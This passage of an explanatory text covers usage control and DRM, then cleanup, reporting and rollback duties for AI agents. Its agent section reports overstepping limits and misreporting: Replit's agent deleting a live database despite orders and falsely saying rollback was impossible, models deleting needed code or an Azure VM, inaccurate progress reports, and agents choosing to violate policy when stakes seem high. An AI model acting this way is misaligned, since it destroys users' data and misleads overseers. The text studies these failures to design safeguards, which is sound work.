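Unlike a simple ban on duplication, such a language distinguishes copying from transferring. Copying creates a second usable version, while a transfer creates a version on the recipient's device and deletes the sender's, much like giving away a printed book. The two devices must complete both steps or neither, so an interrupted transfer leaves the sender with her original and the recipient with nothing. Stefik also described digital tickets, which a device cancels as the customer uses them. A customer who buys a work with three printing tickets can print it three times.

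Xerox's language developed into the eXtensible rights Markup Language (XrML), published in 2000. Its main rival was the first version of ODRL. Coyle's *Digital Rights Management* gives an ODRL fragment that lets a reader display one to five pages of a document. In November 2001, supporters including Adobe, IBM and Nokia submitted ODRL to MPEG, the standards group for digital media. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, MPEG chose XrML as its starting point instead. ODRL was used in mobile phones, and The Cover Pages, an online reference on markup languages, recorded a 2002 Open Mobile Alliance draft based on it.

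These languages could control only what a device can detect. Xerox's version did not include a right to "play for educational purposes", because a device can't detect why somebody is watching a film. The nearest substitute was to require a certificate showing that the user was a teacher or student, although a teacher can also watch a film for fun.

### The trusted-client problem

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2000), in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, objected that such control "assumes a trust paradigm that doesn't exist in the real world". His targets included emails that expire on a set date and documents that people can read but not print. The argument against relying on a customer's device runs as follows:

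1. To play a song or display a document, the device must decrypt it.
2. The key and the decrypted content are therefore on the device, at least briefly.
3. The owner controls the device. She can inspect its memory, alter its software or run that software inside a simulated computer.
4. She can therefore obtain the content and save a copy that no monitor controls.

Stronger encryption doesn't help a publisher restrict what recipients do with content, because recipients must be able to decrypt the content to use it. Encryption normally protects messages between a cooperating sender and recipient from outsiders.

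The argument shows that copying is possible, but it can still be difficult, and much of DRM engineering aims to make it so. The third premise is the easiest to challenge, since a manufacturer can build a device that its owner can't fully inspect. By 2026, many streaming services sent their highest-resolution video only to devices that decrypt it in protected hardware, which suggests that they don't trust ordinary software with it.

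Protected hardware still has to produce something a person can see or hear. Stefik acknowledged that people can photocopy a printed page or film a screen, but argued that these copies lose quality and that hidden marks can help trace them. His argument is stronger for films than for the refund company's list, because a customer's telephone number is just as useful after somebody copies it from the screen by hand.

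### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Before a publisher's server sends content to a device, it must check that the device is running a genuine monitor. In Stefik's design, the customer's device sends a certificate containing its public key, signed by a registry that both sides trust. A thief could copy the certificate, so the server sends the device a random number encrypted with the public key. Only a device with the matching private key can decrypt the number and send it back.

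This exchange proves that the device holds the right key, but not that its software is unchanged. *Remote attestation* adds evidence about the software. A security chip keeps a register, *R*, and updates it before each program starts:

*R*ₙₑw = *H*(*R*ₒₗd ‖ *H*(program))

*H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two strings. Programs can add to the register but can't set it to a value of their choice, so its final value depends on which programs started and in what order. The chip signs this value together with a fresh random number from the server. The server compares the value with the one it expects and releases the decryption key only if they match.

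The refund company could use attestation to release its list only to a computer running an approved viewer, which would discard the key after 30 days. *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework* (Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo, 2013) describes a framework that uses trusted computing technology in this way to support usage control, and applies it to an operating system and an enterprise service bus, the software that carries messages between a company's applications.

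Attestation has three general limits. First, it identifies the viewer but doesn't show that the viewer is free of mistakes, and a flaw in an approved program is present on every machine that runs it. Second, it usually records programs as they start, so an attack on a running program may leave the register unchanged. Third, the owner has the hardware, and if she extracts the chip's signing key, she can produce valid reports for software that isn't running.

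A final, practical limit is that someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its attestation keys. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to intercept the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel machine. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against attackers with such access. Attestation is therefore more useful to a customer renting a server in a large data centre, where few people can open the machine, than to a company sending data to a contractor who keeps the machine in his own office.

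### One leaked copy

If only a few experts can defeat a protection system, a publisher might accept the loss. In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues of Microsoft argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that this would be a mistake. They used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share files, including networks of friends, and made three assumptions:

- Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
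- Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
- Fast connections link the users.

An expert who removes the protection from one film can then supply everybody else, none of whom needs any skill. Numbers make the difficulty clear. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking a usable copy, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a film has a million buyers and only one in 100,000 can and will leak it, the chance of a leak is more than 99.99%. Methods for breaking the protection can spread too. Biddle and colleagues call a system "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from one device works on the others. Their example is the scrambling system on DVDs, which people could defeat with a small program that spread across websites and appeared on T-shirts.

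The conclusion depends on how quickly copies spread. Biddle and colleagues accepted that even weak protection is highly effective if people share files only within small, isolated groups. They also noted that protection makes a legal song less attractive, because a buyer can do less with it than with a pirated one. A shop might therefore earn more by selling unprotected files. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, independent security experts had reached similar conclusions years earlier, and the paper attracted attention partly because it came from Microsoft.

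Later events support part of this forecast. Apple removed copy protection from the music in its iTunes shop in 2009. Film streaming services still used DRM in 2026. It can stop a subscriber from casually saving a film, but it hasn't made unauthorized copies of popular films hard to find.

Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument because few people receive them. If the refund company sends its list to 20 contractors, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. That risk is serious, but the company can reduce it by choosing contractors carefully or using fewer of them, and it knows whom to investigate after a leak.

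The company can also use *fingerprinting*, in which each recipient gets a slightly different copy. It could add one invented customer to each contractor's list, whose telephone number it owns. A sales call to that number would show whose copy had leaked. Biddle and colleagues warn that recipients who compare their copies can find and remove such marks. Two contractors could do this by deleting every name that appears on only one of their lists.

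### Rules for data held by another company

*Distributed usage control* is control over data on other organizations' machines. The company that supplies the data is the data provider, and the company that receives it is the data consumer. *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, by Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, presents a formal model of mechanisms that enforce policies on the consumer's side.

If no mechanism on the consumer's machine can enforce a rule, the provider can substitute a weaker rule whose compliance it can observe, as with the audits described earlier. Any consumer that keeps the original rule must also satisfy the substitute, so that the provider doesn't penalize it wrongly. Suppose the contractor must delete the list within 30 days. The company could instead require the contractor's system to report, by day 30, that it has run a delete command on the file. If the system ran no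 such command, the file is still there, so the contractor has broken the original rule too. But a contractor whose system sends the report may still have broken the original rule, because a report, like an audit, can't rule out a hidden copy.

Some rules also depend on events on several machines. In *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control*, Kelbert and Pretschner give the example of a rule that no more than three employees may ever read a document. Computers that check the count separately face the same race as the two sub-agents sharing a refund budget. A central monitor could prevent this by observing every use, but that would require a lot of communication, so they propose a decentralized design.

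### What a data-space connector checks

A *data space* is a network of organizations that exchange data under shared technical and legal rules, while each keeps its data on its own systems. Each member runs a *connector*, a gateway that offers data to other members and negotiates the terms. The Eclipse Dataspace Components, an open-source project, supply the software for many such connectors. If the refund company and its contractor both used it, they would exchange the list like this:

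1. The contractor's connector finds the list in the company's catalogue, along with a policy written in ODRL, and requests a contract.
2. The company's connector checks the contractor's credentials against the policy, for instance to confirm that it is a certified member of the data space. It can agree, refuse or make a different offer.
3. Both connectors store the agreement.
4. The contractor's connector requests the data. The company's connector checks the policy again and starts the transfer.

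Suppose the agreement requires the contractor to delete the list after 30 days. By then the list is in the contractor's customer database, where neither connector can reach it. The rule may not even affect the negotiation, because the Eclipse policy engine skips any term that developers haven't connected to a function that tests it at a particular stage. Two companies can therefore sign an agreement containing a deletion duty that no program ever evaluates. A deny-biased XACML gateway, by contrast, must refuse access if it receives an obligation it can't interpret.

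The company could add a function that checks whether the contractor has a certificate for its deletion procedures. This would exclude unprepared contractors, but it would not show whether the contractor deletes the data on day 30.

The company's connector has more control over a transfer that continues over time. If the contractor fetches records one by one, the connector can check the policy repeatedly and end the transfer when the contract expires. This lets it enforce "no access after 30 days" for records the contractor hasn't yet fetched.

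### Controls inside the recipient's systems

Controlling the list after it arrives requires the contractor to run its own enforcement software. *LUCON* (Schütte and Brost, 2018) presents a system of the same name, designed for industrial sensor data, that controls how messages move between services. It attaches labels to each message, such as "raw" for unprocessed measurements. Before a message enters another service, LUCON checks its labels and either allows the message, drops it or stops the process with an error. In the paper's example, a factory wants to share data with the manufacturer of its sensors without revealing its production recipes. A LUCON rule drops any message bound for a web address that is still labelled "raw", but lets the message through if an earlier service has blinded the data and removed the label.

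The labels follow messages and not the information in them. Schütte and Brost illustrate the gap with a short program:

```
public := 1
tmp := 0
if secret then tmp := 1
if tmp != 1 then public := 0
```

If the secret is true, "public" ends as 1, and otherwise as 0. The program has revealed the secret without copying it, so "public" doesn't receive the secret's label. Schütte and Brost accept this risk because stricter tracking would stop many harmless processes, and they assume that an attacker doesn't know how the messages are routed.

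A more common difficulty is that most existing services don't support labels. A message loses its labels when it enters such a service, so the policy has to specify which labels the output should carry. If the policy author specifies the wrong labels, LUCON will apply the wrong rules to everything downstream. Before a process runs, LUCON can check every possible route through it and give an example of any route that would break the policy. Checks during the run take only about 12 to 15 milliseconds for a policy of a few hundred rules.

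A LUCON rule can include an obligation, such as writing a log entry, and an alternative decision if the obligation fails. But LUCON must complete the obligation before it carries out the decision, so it can't release a list today on condition that somebody deletes it in 30 days. It could require another service to accept a deletion order before the release, but would then depend on that service to delete the list.

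MYDATA, from the German research organization Fraunhofer, works closer to the application. Developers insert enforcement points into their programs, and a decision point determines whether each one allows an operation, blocks it or changes the data. For example, the contractor's telephone software could show callers a customer's name and number but hide her address. MYDATA can also trigger actions, including scheduled ones, through components that the developers supply. The contractor could use this to delete the list from its database on day 30. The deletion would miss a spreadsheet that an employee had saved elsewhere, unless the contractor had also put an enforcement point there.

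| System | What it controls | What happens to "delete after 30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse connector | Who can agree a contract, and whether a transfer may start or continue | The duty is in the agreement, but the connector doesn't delete data in other applications |
| LUCON | Which labelled messages may enter which services | LUCON can require another service to accept a deletion order |
| MYDATA | Operations in programs where developers have added enforcement points | MYDATA can trigger deletion of the copies its components can reach |

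The three systems could work together, with the Eclipse connector negotiating the terms, LUCON controlling the routes and MYDATA controlling the applications. However, the contractor would still administer LUCON and MYDATA. Schütte and Brost limit each user's policies to the user's own *trust domain*, the set of services under a single authority. They suggest that remote attestation could provide assurance about another organization's domain, but LUCON doesn't include it. Without it, a dishonest contractor could switch these systems off, though they would still help an honest one avoid mistakes.

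### Prevention, audit and penalty

Companies that share data can prevent violations, detect them or penalize them, and the balance between the three depends on the rule.

| Rule for the contractor | Technical prevention | Detection by audit | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only certified contractors may receive the list | Carries the rule, because the company's connector can refuse the transfer | Confirms that the certificates are accurate | Deters false certificates |
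| Do not pass the list on | Blocks the routes that the contractor has put under control | Invented customers can identify the source of a leak | Carries the rule against deliberate leaks |
| Delete the list after 30 days | Deletes the copies that the software can reach | Finds missing deletion reports and some leftover copies | Carries the rule for hidden copies |
| Use the list only to arrange refunds | Can restrict the list to one application | Customers' complaints and call records may reveal other uses | Carries most of the rule |

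Prevention works best for the first rule because the company still has the data when it makes the decision. The last rule is the hardest to automate. A caller performs the same operation whether he opens a customer's record to arrange a refund or to sell her insurance, so the software can't distinguish the two purposes. A penalty also depends on detection, since the company can't claim damages for misuse it never discovers.

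The company can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the list on its own server. If the contractor's callers view one customer at a time through a web page on that server, the gateway can limit how many records each caller opens and end all access when the job is finished. There is then no file to delete from the contractor's computer, though a caller can still write down what she sees. This arrangement costs more to run, and the callers can't work when the server is unavailable, but the company can enforce its limits without the contractor's cooperation.

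## Cleanup, reporting and rollback duties for AI agents

The refund company can't look inside a contractor's computer, but it controls the machines its own agent works on. It can therefore choose who performs each duty that remains when a task ends, and check the result. *Cleanup* means removing whatever the agent created for the task, such as files, passwords, running programs and rented servers. *Reporting* means telling the people in charge what the agent did and what failed. *Rollback* means reversing actions that turn out to be wrong, or that no longer make sense once the rest of the task has failed.

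A policy for any of these duties has to specify five things.

| | Cleanup | Reporting | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent creates something temporary | The task ends or an action fails | Somebody finds a mistake, or the task fails partway |
| Bearer | The agent, or software that outlives it | The agent, or software that has logged its actions | Software that has saved the earlier state, or a person who can authorize a correction |
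| Deadline | A fixed time after creation or after the task ends | Early enough for somebody to act on the report | Before other people rely on the wrong result |
| Evidence | The system that held the item no longer lists it | The report agrees with other systems' records | The earlier state is back, or a receipt exists for the correction |
| Consequence of failure | Other software removes the item and warns its owner | The supervisor receives the raw log | A named person decides how to limit the harm |

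The hardest choice is who should bear the duty. An agent has the best information about why it created a file and whether anybody still needs it, but it may overlook the file or crash before deleting it.

### How often agents leave duties undone

Coding agents often stop before doing everything that security requires. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined two models on programming tasks that have separate tests for function and security. Among runs that passed the functional tests, a missing action contributed to a security failure in 57% of GLM-5.3's runs and 46% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, while a forbidden action contributed in 30% and 34%. A third model judged whether each kind of action had contributed. Missing actions include features that the agent should have written, such as a check that rejects expired logins, so the figures don't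 measure cleanup alone.

The same researchers built ObligationBench, which tests whether a model can read the record of a finished run and list the duties left unfulfilled. Many of these are cleanup duties, such as deleting leftover data or closing a session that is still usable. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the unfulfilled duties and raised a false alarm in 21% of the runs that had none. Five models found an average of 58% when a run had one unfulfilled duty, but only 24% when it had five. Feng and colleagues chose equal numbers of runs with and without unfulfilled duties, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often runs leave duties unfulfilled.

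They also tested reminders. When an agent first tried to stop work, they either let it stop, asked it to recheck for security problems, or gave it a list of missing actions from a model they had trained to produce such lists. The agent produced working and secure solutions to 12 of 186 tasks without a reminder, 15 with the general reminder and 28 with the specific list. With the list, another 22 solutions worked but were insecure.

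Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested whether agents perform delayed tasks at the right time while busy with something else. Their simulated week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00. The score penalizes both missed and mistimed actions:

*F*₁ = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* counts the due actions that the agent performed, *FP* the actions it performed when they weren't due, and *FN* the due actions it missed. The best score was 65.1%. Agents that kept a written list of pending tasks scored 62.8%, with few mistimed actions. Automatically prompting agents every 30 minutes to look for new information helped them find more of the hidden tasks but also led to more mistimed actions, and the score fell to 57.8%.

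Neither experiment measures how often an agent removes its own files and credentials after reaching its main goal. A company has no good reason to assume that its agent will do this.

### Cleaning up, including after a crash

A crashed agent can leave programs running. *MemMux* (2026) describes a program that supervises groups of coding agents, and reports a test in which three Claude Code agents were killed while working. When only the main process was killed, three others kept running and held 525 MiB of memory between them. When MemMux or the terminal program tmux supervised the agents, no processes remained. None of the agents had started a process designed to detach itself from supervision, which would have been a harder test.

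To clean up other kinds of leftovers, software outside the agent needs a list of them. The refund company could build one like this:

1. Before the agent receives a file, credential or server, the gateway records its name, the task it belongs to and an expiry time.
2. The gateway creates the item.
3. When the task ends or the agent's session stops responding, a cleanup service removes everything on the list.
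4. The service asks the system that held each item whether it still exists, and tries again if it does.

If the gateway crashes between the first two steps, the list contains an entry for something that doesn't exist, which is harmless. If the steps were reversed, a crash could leave a server running that nobody knows about. Credentials should also expire within about an hour, so that they stop working even if the cleanup service fails. The company can label cloud servers with the task's number and search for it later.

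This list leaves out temporary changes to things that already existed. In a training scenario that Feng and colleagues wrote for their model, an agent switches on a debugging connection in a company's billing program. Disconnecting doesn't switch it off, and another program could later use it to read private records. The cleanup service has nothing to remove, because the agent created no new file or server. The agent should therefore register each such change before making it, along with the command that reverses it, so the service can run that command after a crash.

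Agents can also remove too much. In *RepoClean* (2026), a test of removing obsolete code, all seven models broke something that had worked before, in a total of 115 runs. One model deleted a component that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that it was gone, and the test passed. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and could not undo the deletion. A cleanup service should delete only items that its list links to the finished task, and a check that the agent didn't write should confirm the deletion.

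### Reporting what happened

An agent can explain why it acted, but its account of the facts may be wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested whether models could report their progress throughout a task. Several named an earlier stage than the one they had reached, and an accurate final report did not mean the earlier ones were accurate. The paper recommends checking progress reports against independent records where these exist.

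An agent's false report can do more harm than the mistake it concerns. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

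Lemkin's posts are the main source for what the agent reported, and they don't establish why it was wrong. The agent may have generated a plausible answer about a Replit feature it had never checked. If Lemkin had believed the report, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Information about whether a backup exists should come from the backup system, and the person in charge should be able to restore data without going through the agent.

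The refund company's gateway can write most of the final report from its log. At 11:00, the report would list refunds of $120 and $230, a refused request for $180, a customer record whose reading was interrupted, and an exported list that still exists. A payment that timed out should appear as "unknown", because somebody might pay it again if it were marked "failed". The agent can add its reasons in a separate field, but if it has crashed, the gateway sends the report without them. The log covers only actions that passed through the gateway, and it can't show whether a refund went to the right customer.

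### What an agent can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly reversing an action. Somebody must have saved the previous state in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. If the agent puts a wrong mark on a customer's account, the gateway can restore the old value if it saved that value first and no outsider has seen the mark. But nobody can reverse an email that sends the exported list to the wrong person.

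Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how fully someone can reverse them. They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 do more than read. They put 115 of the 203 in the most severe class, which includes disclosure to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same and most of the others moved to a more severe class.

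By default, the software asks for approval of any action that it doesn't expect to be exactly reversible. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have produced 1,895 requests. Classifying actions by reversibility therefore didn't reduce the number of interruptions, although it may give the person approving an action better information.

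Restoring an old copy can also destroy later work. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, had somebody else change it, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's changes. Merging preserved those changes if they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping changes for somebody to resolve. If the refund company restored its customer database to reverse one wrong mark, it would also erase every payment recorded since the backup.

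Speed is rarely an obstacle to rollback on a single machine. *Cordon* (2026), which groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, reversed file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. The trials used prepared failures and no language model.

The agent may be the first to detect that its approach has failed, but it doesn't need the power to roll back its changes. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent requests a rollback through a tool that accepts only a reason, and the request itself can't change anything. The surrounding software should restore the agent's working notes along with its files, or the agent may continue as if the undone changes still existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can learn from it.

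### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a *compensating action* may make up for the change, as when a traveller cancels a hotel booking and pays a fee. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the *saga* for long jobs of this kind in 1987. A saga divides a job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

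*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

A refund could have these steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve $120 of the budget | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Pay the customer | Ask for the money back |
| 3 | Mark the account as refunded | Remove the mark |

If step 3 failed, the system would ask for the money back before releasing the reservation. If it released the reservation first, the agent could spend the $120 on another customer while the first still had it. However, if the company owed the first customer the refund, it would do better to retry step 3 until it succeeded than to ask her to return the money. The policy should therefore specify which failures call for a retry and which call for compensation. A compensating action can also fail, and then a person has to decide what to do.

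*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of AI agents. It keeps a record outside the language model of each operation, its compensating action and the dependencies between operations. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to rearrange a family dinner after a flight delay. The instructions required somebody to watch the oven and dinner to start at 6:00, but the model's new plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30. A model that loses track of such constraints could also lose track of a booking it has to cancel. The tests used planning problems, so they give little evidence about cancelling real bookings.

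*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also keeps the language model out of the recovery. It logs the agent's actions and, if the task becomes impossible, undoes them in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes a similar approach in STRATUS, where a separate undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions and the system keeps or reverses each group of actions according to a severity score. POLAR itself looks for a way to reverse an action before allowing it. Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and records, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

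Any undo system has to establish whether the original action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran pairs of trials that were identical except that in the second, a service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived. The main study used two small Llama models and 12 business workflows. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal trials. In the pairs where they completed the normal trial, they also completed the one without confirmation only 46.7% of the time.

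| Method of recovery | Trials with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 53.3% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 45.4% |
| Keep a journal on the agent's side | 51.7% |

Idempotency keys made little difference overall because only three of the 12 services recognized them. The agents caused no duplicates on those three. The journal contained the request but not the service's response, so it didn't show whether the action had happened. A rollback system that can't determine whether a refund went through could ask a customer to return money she never received. Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal work and recovery for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

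### How AgenticRei attaches duties to permissions

The gateway also has to create each duty at the right moment. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present AgenticRei, a prototype in which a permission can carry an obligation. Its policies use Rei, a language for permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's machine, but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. The system handles the request as follows:

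1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the request and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource.
2. A policy engine outside the language model permits or refuses the action. An error or timeout counts as a refusal.
3. If the engine permits the action, it also returns the obligation to notify the officer.
4. An *obligation manager* registers the duty with a deadline before the agent receives the result of the installation.
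5. The agent receives the result, with the text of the duty added to it.
6. If nobody has discharged the duty by the deadline, the manager starts an escalation procedure.

The manager registers the duty itself, so the duty remains even if the agent ignores the added text or crashes before reading it. Cedar and Rego have no built-in equivalent. However, even if the manager registers the duty before the result returns, a system crash just after the installation could leave the duty unregistered. The refund company's gateway avoids this problem by storing each duty before it acts, but it must cancel the duty if the action fails.

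Joshi and colleagues distinguish between issuing an obligation and discharging it. Issuing is deterministic, since a permission that carries a duty always registers it, whatever the language model does. Discharge depends on what the agent does later. The AgenticRei prototype only tracks this against the deadline and leaves it for auditors to examine, so it can't guarantee discharge, and neither can any other monitor that can't perform the required action itself.

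In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the search for obligations. Most of that time was communication, and the policy query itself took less than a millisecond. The measurements cover how quickly the system issues duties, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how often agents fulfil them.

In the more complicated bank example, a payments agent may make a large payment only with approval from the treasury, and must then file a report with a US government agency within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report for exempt customers, and a priority rule makes the dispensation override the duty to report. The published policy gives the 15-day limit only in a comment for human readers, but the obligation manager would need it in a form it can compare with a clock.

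The researchers also plan to store proof that duties have been fulfilled. The security officer's system would send a signed receipt for the notification, and AgenticRei would store it with the duty. An auditor could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt. The prototype doesn't yet verify signatures, and a receipt would prove that the message arrived but not that the officer read it.

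### Penalties for breaking a rule

A penalty can influence an agent's plan before a duty fails, whereas escalation brings in a person afterward. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses penalties in a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program's policies are written in AOPL, a language for authorizations and obligations. Each schedule gets penalty points for breaking policies, and the program looks for the schedule with the fewest points.

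For example, understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. If a shift needs three nurses and has one, the penalty is 5 + (3 − 1) = 7. Splitting a nurse's two weekly days off adds 3 points. The program would therefore split one nurse's days off to avoid understaffing that shift. A separate rule forbids a shift with no nurses.

Penalties help when an agent can't fulfil every duty. If the storage system were about to close for maintenance, the refund agent might have to choose between deleting the list on time and notifying the supervisor on time. With a penalty of 7 for late deletion and 3 for late notification, it would delete the list first. But a penalty also lets an agent break a rule if the result seems to justify it. Joshi and colleagues describe an extension of the language, AOPL-P, that lets an agent deliberately choose a plan that violates its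 policy when the stakes are high. The refund company should therefore keep its $500 budget as an absolute limit.

The nurse scheduler calculates its penalties exactly. A language model given the points only in its instructions may not, and the company would need a separate planning program to compare the model's options. Merhout and Inclezan evaluated how people rated the scheduler's explanations, so their results don't show whether penalties would make other agents more reliable.

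### A complete policy for the refund agent

The complete policy also stops refunds after the task closes and repeat refunds to the same customer, which the company's original rules did not prevent. The gateway enforces these permissions:

- The agent may pay a refund only while the task is open, to a customer whose account carries the overcharge mark, and within the remaining budget. The gateway reserves the money and replaces the mark with "refund pending" in one atomic step, and the payment system checks the authorization again as it commits the payment.
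- The agent may read customer records only while the task is open.
- The agent may pay a refund of $200 or more, or export a list, only after the gateway has stored the duty that follows from it.
- The agent keeps the right to delete any list it has exported until no copy remains.

A duty service stores the duties and their deadlines, and continues to run if the agent or gateway crashes.

| Duty | Who discharges it | Deadline | What proves it | If it fails |
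|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the supervisor of a refund of $200 or more | The duty service | 1 hour after the refund | A delivery receipt from the supervisor's inbox | The gateway blocks further large refunds and the head of finance receives a warning |
| Delete an exported list | The agent; otherwise the cleanup service, 1 hour after the task closes or 23 hours after the export, whichever is sooner | 24 hours after the export | The storage system finds no file at any location where the gateway recorded a copy | The supervisor deletes the list and informs the data protection officer |
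| Withdraw credentials and stop processes when the task closes or the session crashes | The cleanup service | 5 minutes | The credential issuer and the operating system list nothing active for the task, except the right to delete the list | The engineer on call shuts down the agent's machine |
| Report what the agent did, what failed and what is unknown | The gateway, with an explanation from the agent if it is running | 30 minutes after the task closes or the session crashes | The totals match the payment system's records, and the supervisor's inbox returns a receipt | The supervisor receives the raw log, and the agent gets no new tasks |
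| Correct a wrong refund | A named finance officer, using the payment system | A decision within one working day of discovery | A receipt for the returned money, or the officer's signed decision to accept the loss | The head of finance takes over the case |

Suppose the agent's session crashes at 11:01, a minute after the supervisor closes the task. The duty service sent notice of the $230 refund at 09:20 and has the receipt. By 11:06, the cleanup service has withdrawn the agent's other credentials and stopped its remaining processes. By 11:30, the supervisor has a report showing $350 paid, $150 left and one list still on the disk. She can save any results she needs before the cleanup service deletes the list at 12:00. If the storage system is down then, the cleanup service can retry until 09:30 the next day.

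The finance officer reads the report and finds that the $120 refund at 09:00 went to a customer whose account somebody had marked by mistake. The gateway restores the account's correct status, and the officer asks the customer to return the money. If the customer refuses, the officer either pursues the debt or signs a decision to accept the loss.
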